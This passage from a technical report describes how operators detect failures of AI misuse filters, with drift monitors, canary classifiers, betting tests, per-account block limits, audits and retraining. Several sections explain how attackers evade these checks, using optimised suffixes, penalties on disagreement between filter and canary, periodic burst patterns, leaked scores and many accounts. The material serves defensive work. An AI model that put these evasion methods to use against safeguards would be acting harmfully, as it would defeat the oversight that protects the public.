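Leong's main monitor uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The operator first saves a set of reference scores from normal traffic. The monitor then compares these with the scores of the latest w items, called the window. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores that are x or lower, and F_w(x) the same share for the window. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two at any score:

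D = max over x of |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the latest scores are 0.2 or lower, D is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit. To choose the limit, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, noted the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

In each test, 500 harmless prompts came first and 300 prompts from a different collection followed. There were five such collections:

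- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased
- prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- real jailbreaks from public databases
- harmful prompts with an ending that an automated attack had optimised to fool a classifier

Leong ran every combination of classifier and collection 20 times at each of two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. A run counted as a validated detection if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a parallel stream with no change. This happened in 86.8% of runs. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 items after the change.

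The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. The monitor reacted to all 800 streams, but in these runs it went off too early or also on the unchanged stream. Across all runs, 5.6% of the unchanged streams, each 500 prompts long, triggered an alarm. A service that handles a million items a day processes 2,000 such streams, so the same rate would mean more than 100 false alarms a day.

Real traffic would probably produce even more false alarms. Leong tested one of the classifiers, a version of the language model DeBERTa, on a mixture of harmless requests that included computer code, creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because the KS test reacts to any difference in scores. Setting a new limit using the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

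### A change in scores is not a loss of accuracy

The streams in the main experiment went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful prompts. A working classifier gives harmful prompts high scores, and the monitor reacts to those scores, so many of the 800 alarms may have come from classifiers that had not failed. Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a fall in accuracy.

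Operators worry more about harmful items that get low scores. Leong tested this case with 22 prompts that had got past DeBERTa. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of these prompts scored about as low as harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that the attack hadn't targeted, gave most of them high scores, and the monitor on its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

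D has this weakness because it depends only on scores. If an attack gives a harmful item the score of a typical harmless one, the item itself does not show up in D. The only sign is that there are fewer high scores than before, which also happens when fewer harmful items arrive.

The exact figures may also be unreliable. The study is a preprint by a single author, and its latest version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one. The test software cut off 200 of the 300 long texts before the harmful passage, so the classifiers scored only their harmless padding.

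### Why rare attacks escape

A score monitor also struggles when attacks are a small part of the traffic. Suppose a share e of items changes and the rest stays the same. If G_old and G_new are the score distributions of those items before and after the change, the difference between the old and new traffic at any score x is

e × |G_new(x) − G_old(x)|

The two distributions can differ by at most 1, so the true KS distance is at most e. It is detectable only if it exceeds the differences that chance produces between samples. For two samples of n items each, chance alone pushes the measured distance D above approximately √(−ln(α/2) / n) with probability α, by a standard approximation. For n = 100 and α = 5%, this threshold is about 0.19. For D to reach the 5% threshold when the true distance is e, each sample needs about 3.69 / e² items.

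| Share of traffic that changes | Items needed in each sample | Time to collect one sample at a million items a day |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 100 | 9 seconds |
| 10% | 370 | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 37,000 | 53 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 3.7 days |

These figures are optimistic because D reaches e only if all the changed items move from one side of some score to the other. Even then, chance can make the measured distance smaller, so the test could miss the change up to about half the time.

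The last row matches the example from the first section, with 1,000 harmful items among a million a day. Larger samples wouldn't solve the problem, because a test that can detect a 0.1% change in attacks can also detect a 0.1% change in honest traffic, which school holidays could cause.

Methods that accumulate small changes over time, such as CUSUM and EWMA, are more sensitive. CUSUM, applied to miss rates in the section on payment fraud, also works on scores. EWMA is an average that gives recent scores more weight. In Leong's simulation, the KS monitor with a window of 100 reliably detected a change only when it affected about 20% of items. CUSUM and EWMA detected a change that affected 4% of items, after about 920 to 930 items.

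A change of 4% is still 40 times as large as the one in the example. On mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate also rose to nearly 100% in one run but hardly changed in another run of nominally the same experiment, a contradiction Leong didn't resolve.

### Watching a narrower slice

Rare attacks are easier to detect in a smaller part of the traffic. Suppose the 1,000 harmful items are all among 10,000 daily requests about one dangerous subject. If all the harmful items change, 10% of those requests change, and the test needs about 370 items per sample, which arrive in less than an hour.

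Monitoring more slices makes false alarms more likely, but correcting for this takes little extra data. With 100 slices, the operator can keep the overall chance of a false alarm in one round of tests at 5% by testing each slice at the 0.05% significance level. This raises the sample size from about 370 to 830, which takes about two hours to collect. Choosing the right slices is harder, since an attacker may disguise a request so that it seems to concern another subject.

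*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests specialised monitors on a classifier for toxic online comments. One compares the text of all comments with earlier text. The others track insults aimed at people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, how toxic it judges comments to be, and how many toxic comments it misses. An alarm from any monitor triggers an update of the classifier.

The researchers tested the monitors in two situations. In the first, they trained the classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments collection and tested it on comments from 2017. In the second, they tested a classifier on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to be hard for classifiers to recognise.

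| Monitor | Needs human labels? | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text | No | quiet | quiet |
| Identity attacks | Yes | alarm | not available |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | quiet | alarm |
| Predicted toxicity | No | quiet | alarm |
| Missed toxic comments | Yes | alarm | alarm |

Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring all text together isn't enough, and the results support this. But in the Civil Comments test, none of the monitors that work without labels raised an alarm, while missed toxic comments rose from about 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments. The two monitors that did raise an alarm relied on human labels, which a live service wouldn't have in time. The researchers suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews, lists of high-risk words or disagreement between models, but didn't test them.

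The results also depend on where the alarm limits are set. The monitor for all text reached 0.28 on DynaHate, just below its limit of 0.30, so a slightly lower limit would have triggered an alarm. The paper doesn't report how often the monitors go off when nothing has changed.

After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples, chosen mainly because the classifier is likely to get them wrong. On DynaHate, this raised the detection rate from 71% to 85%. The published detection rate for randomly chosen examples is 82%, but the reported number of misses implies about 86%, so it is unclear whether DriftGuard's way of choosing examples works better than picking them at random.

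A slice can also consist of the items about which the classifier is least certain. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) describe their earlier method, margin density drift detection, in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*. It tracks the share of items that fall in this region of least certainty, called the classifier's margin. For classifiers without a natural margin, the operator trains several models on different features and counts the items on which they strongly disagree.

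They report that the method did about as well as a detector that had every label. It also gave fewer false alarms than one that monitored all the features, because many changes in traffic don't affect the margin. It should detect altered spam that scores just below the threshold, as in the game by Dalvi and colleagues. But a spammer who keeps adding innocent words could move a message out of the margin altogether.

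### A second classifier as a canary

A canary classifier scores the same items as the main filter, and the operator treats strong disagreement between the two as an alarm. This also narrows the search for missed attacks, because an attack that fools only the main filter gets a low score from that filter and a high one from the canary.

To test this, Leong used an automated attack to add text to 100 harmful prompts. The attack used DeBERTa's internals to find text that lowered its score. DeBERTa then passed 49 of the prompts, including two that it would have passed anyway. Leong measured how many of the 49 other classifiers could flag:

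| Canary | Prompts flagged, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 (75.5%) |
| Text-Moderation | 46 (93.9%) |
| Both | 48 (98.0%) |
| Both, plus ShieldGemma | 48 (98.0%) |

With random text of the same length, Llama Guard flagged only 12%, so the canary wasn't just reacting to gibberish. The best canary was Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture as DeBERTa but a different training history. This is surprising because similar filters can share blind spots, as the previous section explained, but this attack exploited details of one particular model. Four models are too few to establish whether similar or different architectures generally make better canaries.

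False alarms could be a serious problem. Leong set the disagreement limit so that 5% of unattacked inputs exceeded it. If harmless traffic behaved the same way, a service handling a million items a day would get 50,000 alarms a day.

General-purpose language models did better. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, flagged 84% of the 49 prompts and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones when Leong asked it to rate how dangerous each prompt was. At that rate, a million harmless prompts would produce 7,000 false alarms, so an operator would need to watch for a rise in alarms instead of investigating each one. The model costs about $33 per million prompts. GPT-5.1 flagged 94% of the 49 prompts, with a similar false-alarm rate, at about nine times the cost.

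These models were hard to fool because their outputs depended mostly on the underlying request, not the added text. They were less reliable in other languages. When Leong translated the prompts into Spanish, GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 84% to 63%.

A canary helps only when it disagrees with the filter. In another of Leong's tests, disagreement flagged just one of 50 harmful prompts. Both classifiers gave most of these prompts high scores, so the filter would have blocked them anyway. But disagreement would also miss harmful prompts that both classifiers scored low.

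### Attackers who also target the canary

An attacker who targets only the filter rarely fools the canary too. Of 50 prompts that had got past DeBERTa in Leong's test, none also got past Llama Guard. Fooling both is much easier for an attacker who has copies of both models. Leong attacked two versions of a larger DeBERTa, from different stages of its training, by trying to lower both scores at once. Of the 13 prompts that both versions had originally judged harmful, 6 then got past both.

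Leong also tried an attack that explicitly penalises disagreement. It looks for text that minimises

f_A + λ × (f_B − f_A)²

f_A is the filter's score, f_B is the canary's, and λ controls how strongly the attacker avoids disagreement between the two. If the canary's score stays fixed, this expression is lowest when f_A is 1 / (2λ) below f_B. With λ = 2 and a canary score close to 1, the search therefore tends to stall at a filter score of about 0.75, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so the filter still blocks the prompt.

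The filter blocked 14 of 20 prompts in this test, and the median gap between the scores was 0.25, as predicted. But with another pair of models, it blocked only 3 of 10. The attacker can also choose a smaller λ. In further tests, the filter blocked 60% of prompts when λ was 8 but only 25% when λ was 0.5.

A smaller λ lets the attacker accept more disagreement, which the canary can detect. If an attacker can't lower the canary's score, any prompt that gets past the filter will produce disagreement. Protection therefore depends on keeping attackers from learning how to lower that score. This is one reason to use the canary only as an alarm. If it also blocked items, attackers could study it by submitting prompts and seeing which got through, as UK AISI's automated jailbreak did with Anthropic's classifiers.

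### Monitors that return no score

A monitor can also fail because it stops producing scores. Reasoning models can be accurate monitors, but they work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and this text counts towards the operator's limit on reply length. A low limit saves money but may leave no room for the score.

Leong gave 100 prompts to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a limit of 16 tokens. All three used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no valid scores. With a limit of 500 tokens, each returned at least 99 valid scores and separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

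The effect of an empty reply depends on how the operator's software handles it. Leong's software counted it as the maximum risk. In an early test, 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous, largely for this reason. Software that counts an empty reply as safe would let every harmful prompt through without reporting an error.

An intermediate limit could be even more misleading. Half of o3's replies to simple harmless prompts contained a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but it took a limit of 117 to get valid scores in half of the replies to harmful prompts with attack text. According to Leong's fitted curves, a limit of 80 would produce valid scores for more than 99% of the harmless prompts but only about 15% of the harmful ones. An operator who tested the limit on simple harmless prompts would think the monitor worked. The harmful prompts were also longer, so length may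 explain part of the difference.

Missing scores are easy to detect without labels, unlike a fall in accuracy. The operator only has to count the replies that contain a valid score, and treat a missing score as an error instead of replacing it with a number.

### Checking after every item

Most statistical tests assume that someone collects the data and tests it once. A monitor tests repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely. If an operator runs an independent test at the 5% level every day and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

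Sequential tests avoid this problem. One type works like a series of imaginary bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after every item:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t × (s_t − μ))

Here s_t is the item's score, μ is the normal average score, and λ_t is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before it receives the item. This λ is unrelated to the attacker's penalty. If the average score is still μ, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, no matter how often the operator checks. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

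Suppose the normal average is 0.1 and the monitor always bets with λ = 2. An item that scores 0.1 leaves the wealth unchanged, while one that scores 0 multiplies it by 0.8. If items start scoring 0.3, each one multiplies the wealth by 1.4. Starting from 1, the wealth passes 20 after nine items.

The guarantee depends on the details. Leong found that an intermediate version of the software chose each bet after seeing the item. In a simulation with no change, this version raised a false alarm in 40% of streams of 500 items, compared with 0.7% for the corrected version. (Leong hadn't used the faulty version for any published results.)

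The guarantee also requires knowing the true average, which an operator can only estimate. If the estimate is slightly too low, the bets are slightly favourable, and the wealth may eventually reach 20 even though nothing has changed. When Leong estimated the average from 500 scores, the false-alarm rate over 500 items was between 1.0% and 4.5%, compared with at most 0.8% when the average was known. A busy service processes 500 items in less than a minute, so even a small error in the estimate could matter. The guarantee also doesn't cover real changes in honest traffic.

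The betting test detected the change in all 120 streams in Leong's comparison, but it needed an average of 35.7 items to do so, compared with 27.5 for the KS monitor using the same reference scores.

Leong also tested a version that starts a new series of bets with every item and keeps the latest 50 running. It raised false alarms in at most 1% of unchanged streams for all four classifiers, without separate tuning for each. But it detected only 57% to 77% of the changes in the scores of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Leong measured the low false-alarm rate but didn't prove that it holds for longer streams.

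### Changes designed to escape a detector

Attackers can also design a change to fool the drift detector. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) studies detectors that compare items from two time windows. It proves that, with unlimited data, such a detector misses a change whenever both windows in every pair it compares have the same average mix of items.

Suppose a detector compares the latest 100 items with the 100 before them, and an attacker sends a burst of 20 harmful items at the same point in every cycle of 100. Any window of 100 items then contains exactly 20 harmful ones, so every comparison gives the same result even though the mix keeps changing within each cycle. The detector could still notice the start of the attack, unless the attack began before monitoring did.

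A monitor with a fixed reference, like Leong's, is harder to evade. To go undetected, an attack's average mix must also match the reference, so the reference must already have contained harmful items when the operator collected it. An operator can therefore rule out this kind of attack by checking the reference items by hand.

Using more than one window length also helps. In one test by Hinder and colleagues, a repeating pattern escaped a detector with a reference of 100 items, but the same detector found it easily with a reference of 150. An attacker facing two detectors has to find a pattern that escapes both. In theory, no pattern can do this when the detectors compare neighbouring windows and their window lengths have no common factor, such as 100 and 151.

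Hinder and colleagues caution that these patterns may be numerically unstable. The patterns would also be hard to produce on a public service, where an attacker doesn't know how many items other people are sending at the same time.

The same theory can help an operator avoid false alarms. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes between weekdays and weekends. A detector with one-day windows mostly flagged weekends, while one with one-week windows mostly flagged the leak. A spam filter's operator could use one-week windows to avoid alarms caused by the weekly cycle of office mail, but the detector would then tend to miss an attack that followed the same cycle.

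Sethi and Kantardzic argue that operators should plan for detection when they design the filter, because attackers study the filter before they try to evade it. Their method, Predict-Detect, uses a group of models designed with future attacks in mind. They report that in tests with simulated attacks on cybersecurity data, it detected changes that conventional methods missed even with some labels. It needed labels for fewer than 6% of items on average.

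Sethi and Kantardzic also warn against making a filter so strict that attackers can evade it only by imitating harmless items perfectly. A detector can't find such attacks, and retraining on the same features can't separate them from harmless items. They would therefore accept a filter that is slightly easier to evade if the operator can still detect the attacks and recover from them.

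## Thresholds, audits and retraining that shorten a failure

An operator's routine decisions about where to set a filter's threshold, what to do with an account after a block, and whether to have anyone read the items that pass all affect how long a failure lasts. Some common choices make a failing filter appear to work.

### Fixed, floating and double thresholds

When the detection rate fell from 95% to 20% in the first section's example, the operator could at least see that the filter was blocking fewer items. An operator who resets the threshold every day to keep the number of blocks constant loses that sign. They might do this because they only have enough staff to handle the complaints from that many blocks. The bank that checked 100 alerts a day had a similar quota.

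| | Ordinary day | Failing filter, fixed threshold | Failing filter, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total blocked | 1,949 | 1,199 | 1,949 |
| Harmful items blocked | 950 | 200 | about 200 |
| Harmless items blocked | 999 | 999 | about 1,749 |
| Misses | 50 | 800 | about 800 |

The last column assumes that the missed items now score like ordinary harmless ones, so lowering the threshold far enough to block 750 more items catches hardly any of the missed ones. The operator still has two clues: the threshold has to fall to fill the quota, and about 75% more harmless senders have reason to complain. Anyone who uses this design should therefore track the threshold as closely as the number of blocks.

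A quota also fails when attacks increase. If 3,000 harmful items arrive instead of 1,000, a working filter with a fixed threshold misses 150. A filter limited to 1,949 blocks misses at least 1,051, even if it ranks every item perfectly.

Setting the threshold on a fixed reference collection is safer because attackers can't change the collection, so a new attack can't move the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set some of their thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Leong froze the score monitor's reference for a similar reason. But honest traffic also changes, so an old reference gradually becomes a poor guide to how many honest users the filter will block.

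With two thresholds, the filter blocks items above the upper one, passes items below the lower one and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The cost rule from the first section gives both thresholds. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, reviewing an item with probability of harm p is better than passing it when p × M is more than R, where M is the cost of a miss. Reviewing is better than blocking when (1 − p) × F is more than R, where F is the cost of a false positive. The operator should therefore review items with p between R / M and 1 − R / F. If a false positive costs $10, a miss $990 and a review $2, the best single threshold, 1%, is replaced by a review band from 0.2% to 80%.

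The band may contain more items than reviewers can read. If 0.2% of a million daily items fall into it and each takes two minutes to review, the work adds up to about 67 hours a day. Some operators automate this step. Anthropic's cascade escalates suspicious exchanges to a better classifier, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes delaying a reply to a suspicious user while the company runs further checks.

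Human review of items in the band produces labels within hours, which a single threshold doesn't. If the share of harmful items in the band doubles in a week, attackers are probably learning to keep their scores just below the upper threshold. A wide margin like Fable's would also stop many of these items, but it wouldn't produce any labels for the operator.

### Counting blocks per account

An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. If the operator closes the account after 20 blocks, that chance falls to about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰), even though the filter is the same.

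The same limit helps less when the filter is weaker. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, a monitor for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. OpenAI acknowledged that this figure didn't account for people who reword a prompt and try again, and relied partly on human oversight to catch them. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would have about a 23% chance of getting through at least once.

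An attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts. With 50 accounts, the attacker again has 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance of success. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore measures a defence by how many accounts an attacker has to create, assuming each one requires a resource such as a valid phone number or credit card. In the example, an attacker would need about 50 accounts on average, or $500 at $10 each.

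Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure how much time account bans add to an attack. Their hypothetical AI company suspends suspicious accounts, then warns the users and finally bans them, and it checks identities so that a banned user can't easily return. Banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the company only tells them when it would have banned them. A separate team estimates how long it takes to get a new account, and the company adds that time for each ban. If it takes ten hours, 50 accounts add about 500 hours to the attack.

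Some attackers have far more than 50 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A network of that size could make 380,000 blocked attempts without any account reaching the limit of 20, although these campaigns were not trying to find a bypass.

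Operators can respond by counting blocks across linked accounts. Anthropic found some networks of linked accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says a ban may extend to a user's other accounts. The total number of blocks can also reveal an attack, however many accounts the attacker uses. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred blocked queries are plenty to alert defenders. That seems right for a small service, but 300 extra blocks in a day would be easier to overlook on one that normally blocks 1,949 items and has large daily swings in traffic.

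*Blacklight* (2020) describes a defence for neural networks that rejects every query that looks like part of an attack instead of banning the sender. The defence works without identifying the attacker's accounts, but only if it recognises most of the attack queries.

Honest users can reach the limit too. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone would have to send about 20,000 harmless requests to be blocked 20 times. A chemist whose harmless questions trigger the filter 5% of the time would need only 400. The operator can reduce this problem by counting only recent blocks and warning users first. OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests, and cuts off its access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. It also lets developers attach an identifier to each of their users, so that the whole organisation doesn't lose access because of one user's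 behaviour.

Counting blocked requests catches people who search for a bypass on the service itself, but not someone who copies a working bypass from a friend and gets through on the first attempt.

### Why exact scores help attackers

A blocked attempt is much more useful to an attacker who learns its score. In a hypothetical example, a filter blocks anything that scores 60 or more, and a harmful request scores 89. The attacker can think of 100 changes, of which ten lower the score by 5 points each and the rest do nothing. The attacker can make only six changes without spoiling the request, so all six must come from those ten to bring the score down to 59.

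Suppose an attacker has 100 possible changes to a blocked input, ten of which lower the filter's score, and any six of those ten together get the input through. If the filter returns scores, the attacker can test each change once, find the ten that work and combine six of them, which takes 101 queries. If the filter returns only a verdict, all 100 tests return "blocked", and choosing six changes at random succeeds about once in 5.7 million tries.

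Real attackers usually do better than random guessing. UK AISI's automated jailbreak succeeded using only verdicts, but it needed far more queries than the search by Nasr and colleagues, which received scores. The two attacks targeted different filters, so the gap doesn't measure how much scores help, but it is in the direction we would expect from the example.

Hiding scores works well with limits on blocks, since an attacker who can't see scores needs more attempts and so collects more blocks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* points out that researchers often count blocked and successful queries the same, but in practice a blocked one can trigger rate limits, block lists or human review. A business that buys a filter may need the scores to set its own threshold, but it doesn't have to show them to its users.

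The operator can still use the scores internally. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a method that flags accounts with many items close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. The alarm may come late, because an attacker that close to the boundary may be about to succeed. The method also counts items per account, so an attacker can avoid it by spreading them across several accounts.

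### Auditing the items that passed

The most direct way to find misses is to read a sample of what the filter passed. After the collapse in the example, 800 of about 998,800 passed items are harmful. A random audit sample of 1,000 passed items would contain 0.8 harmful ones on average, with a 45% chance of containing none.

One clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the filter works, but several in a row are stronger evidence. If the filter has collapsed, the chance that daily audits find nothing falls to 9% after three days and 4% after four. A working filter also misses 50 harmful items a day, so a single find doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If the operator raises an alarm when a week's audits find at least two harmful items, the alarm will catch a collapsed filter 98% of the time and go off in about 5% of weeks when the filter is working.

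Measuring the number of misses takes more work than noticing that it has risen. To estimate it with a standard error of 20%, an auditor needs to find about 25 misses, which means reading roughly 31,000 items, or 520 hours of work at a minute each. Auditors also have to be very accurate, because if they mistake one harmless item in 1,000 for a harmful one, a daily audit produces more false finds than real ones. A second person should therefore check every find.

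An audit is much more efficient if the operator knows where to look. If half of the 800 misses are in a suspect slice of 10,000 items, 4% of that slice is harmful. Auditing 1,000 items from it would find about 40 harmful ones, compared with two or three when the filter is working normally. Auditing only 100 would find about four, with less than a 2% chance of finding none.

The slice could be requests about one dangerous subject, or items that a canary and the filter classify differently. Items that pass soon after several blocks on the same account are also worth checking, because an attacker may have just found a bypass.

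The other 400 misses are outside the slice, and attackers who learn which subject the operator audits can disguise their requests as something else. A clean slice could mean either that the filter works or that the attackers have moved. It makes sense to focus most of the auditing on suspect slices but still audit some items at random. The random sample can reveal an unexpected problem but is too small to measure how large the problem is. If the operator reads only 100 of the items outside the slice, each miss it finds represents nearly 10,000 items.

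Auditing only items that score just below the threshold can catch many of a filter's ordinary mistakes, as well as spammers who stop adding words as soon as a message passes, but it misses attacks that push scores much lower. If the threshold is 60 and an attack lowers a harmful item's score from 90 to 5, an auditor who reads only items between 50 and 60 will never see it. Such an audit would also have missed most of the prompts that got past DeBERTa in one of Leong's tests. A two-threshold design has the same weakness if nobody reads anything below the review band.

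### Replaying known attacks

An operator can also send old attacks through the filter every day and count how many it blocks. This needs no new labels. A fixed filter normally classifies the same item the same way, so any change in the result means something in the system has changed. The test could reveal that an embedding update has broken a classifier, or that a retrained spam filter no longer catches an old trick. It should check what users would receive as well as the scores, to catch errors like the one that let flagged text through in Anthropic's prototype.

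Replaying old attacks against a filter can't show that attackers have changed. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Replaying the first month's jailbreaks would have given the same low miss rate at the end as at the beginning.

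Piet and colleagues also developed a monitor that uses old harmful questions to test new prompts. When the model gives an apparently harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and combines it with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak.

The researchers tested this monitor on two kinds of automated attack that were missing from their data. It detected 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, whereas a regularly retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. But the monitor was less accurate than the retrained detector on the jailbreaks in the main collection. It also depends on a moderation tool to recognise harmful answers, so an answer disguised well enough to fool that tool would never reach the test. Its false-positive rate of about 1% makes it more useful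 for flagging cases for human review than for blocking requests.

### Retraining on the filter's own verdicts

Retraining can repair a filter after a failure, and it may help the filter keep up with gradual changes even without new human labels. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same share as when they retrained it with correct labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%.

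This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most of them correctly. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the detector retrained on its own labels caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly less than the 98.0% caught by a detector they never retrained.

They also tried to save computing power by retraining only on the half of the items about which the detector was least certain, and its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. The detector's own labels are least reliable for these items, so this isn't evidence against having people label them.

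The data changed slowly partly because of how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. They produced about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by repeatedly sampling 76 prompts from a public website, choosing popular ones more often. They also assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector. If someone found a complete bypass, the detector would label those prompts harmless and train on its own mistakes, as a fraud filter does when nobody disputes a fraudulent charge.

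### Sangfor's self-evolving guardrail

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a refusal classifier that businesses put in front of their AI models. Since April 2026, the company has updated it mainly with a system of AI agents. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that the system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Each update they describe took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand.

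The system looks for harmful subjects that were missing from the training data. It converts each conversation x into an embedding φ(x) and calculates a novelty score from the ten most similar training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a conversation that closely resembles its neighbours scores near 0. Sangfor scores each training example against the others in the same way and sets the cut-off at the 99th percentile of those scores. The system keeps conversations above the cut-off and groups similar ones. Once a group has 30 members, Sangfor's security team decides whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

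The grouping keeps the workload manageable, because even if a million conversations all resembled the training data, about 10,000 of them would exceed the cut-off by chance. But with a minimum of 30, this alarm can't detect a bypass that only a few people have used, which matters for a service where a single dangerous answer can do serious harm.

Once the team has confirmed and described a threat, the agents write and check about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. They keep every example the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some easy ones, and train a new version on these and the examples from earlier rounds. A basic update takes about two hours of human work, eight hours of writing and checking examples, and six hours of training. Some updates need another eight hours of corrective training. Ming and colleagues say the system takes roughly a fifth as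 long as the manual process, but that is true only when the manual process is near the slow end of its range.

Before release, the new version has to pass a replay test based on the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of blocked items that are harmful. It must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and may lose at most 5 points on any earlier one. Each version is compared only with the previous one, so the score on an old threat could in theory fall by 30 points over six updates without failing the test. This didn't happen in the published series, where the score for harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese was 96.65 after the first update and 96.24 after the sixth.

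The system resolved every threat except an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the security team took over after two failed attempts.

These are Sangfor's own figures, and the update times don't include the time taken to discover a threat. People discovered most threats. The security team collects new jailbreak techniques from customers, its own tests, research papers and online forums, because Sangfor considers automatic detection of them unreliable. Even new harmful subjects are found mainly through customers, according to Ming and colleagues. They keep human confirmation partly because it makes the system harder to poison.

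Late discovery can cancel out much of the benefit of a faster update. The collapsed filter in the example has 750 extra misses a day, so an update that takes 16 to 24 hours allows 500 to 750 of them, while one that takes 40 to 90 hours allows about 1,250 to 2,800. If the operator takes 45 days to discover the failure, 33,750 extra misses accumulate before either update begins.

The published tests also use recorded traffic and reproductions of known attacks. Unlike the test of LADE, they don't measure how well an update holds up once attackers respond to it.

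How quickly a company must respond to a bypass depends on how quickly an attacker can do harm with it. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all of a company's safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so the company's one-month deadline for a response is short enough. They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, and the three-month figure reflects their assumption that misuse takes sustained work. They say a month would be too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within a few days. Even a one-day update could then be too slow, and the company might have to restrict access while it works on a repair.

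### Which alarm catches which failure

An operator can cover more kinds of failure by choosing alarms with different blind spots.

| Alarm | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total blocks at a fixed threshold | A large fall in detection when attacks are common | Rare attacks, and failures that look like a quiet day |
| Score monitor | Changes that affect many items | Rare attacks, and harmful items that score like harmless ones |
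| Canary classifier | Attacks that fool only the main filter | Attacks that fool both classifiers |
| Blocks per account | Attackers searching for a bypass on the service | Ready-made bypasses, and attackers with many accounts |
| Review between two thresholds | Items that attackers have pushed just below the upper threshold | Items that attackers have pushed below the review band |
| Random audit of passed items | Any common miss that an auditor can recognise | Rare misses, unless the sample is very large |
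| Audit of a suspect slice | Rare misses concentrated in that slice | Attacks disguised as something else |
| Replay of known attacks | Faulty updates and software errors | New attacks |
| Novelty score with grouping | Unfamiliar subjects in at least 30 similar conversations | Attacks with few users, and attacks that resemble training data |
| Delayed labels, such as chargebacks | Harm that victims notice and report | Unreported harm, and any failure still within the label delay |
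| Outside reports and bounties | Bypasses that someone finds and reports | Bypasses that attackers keep secret |
| Share of valid monitor replies | A monitor that has stopped returning scores | A monitor that returns wrong scores |
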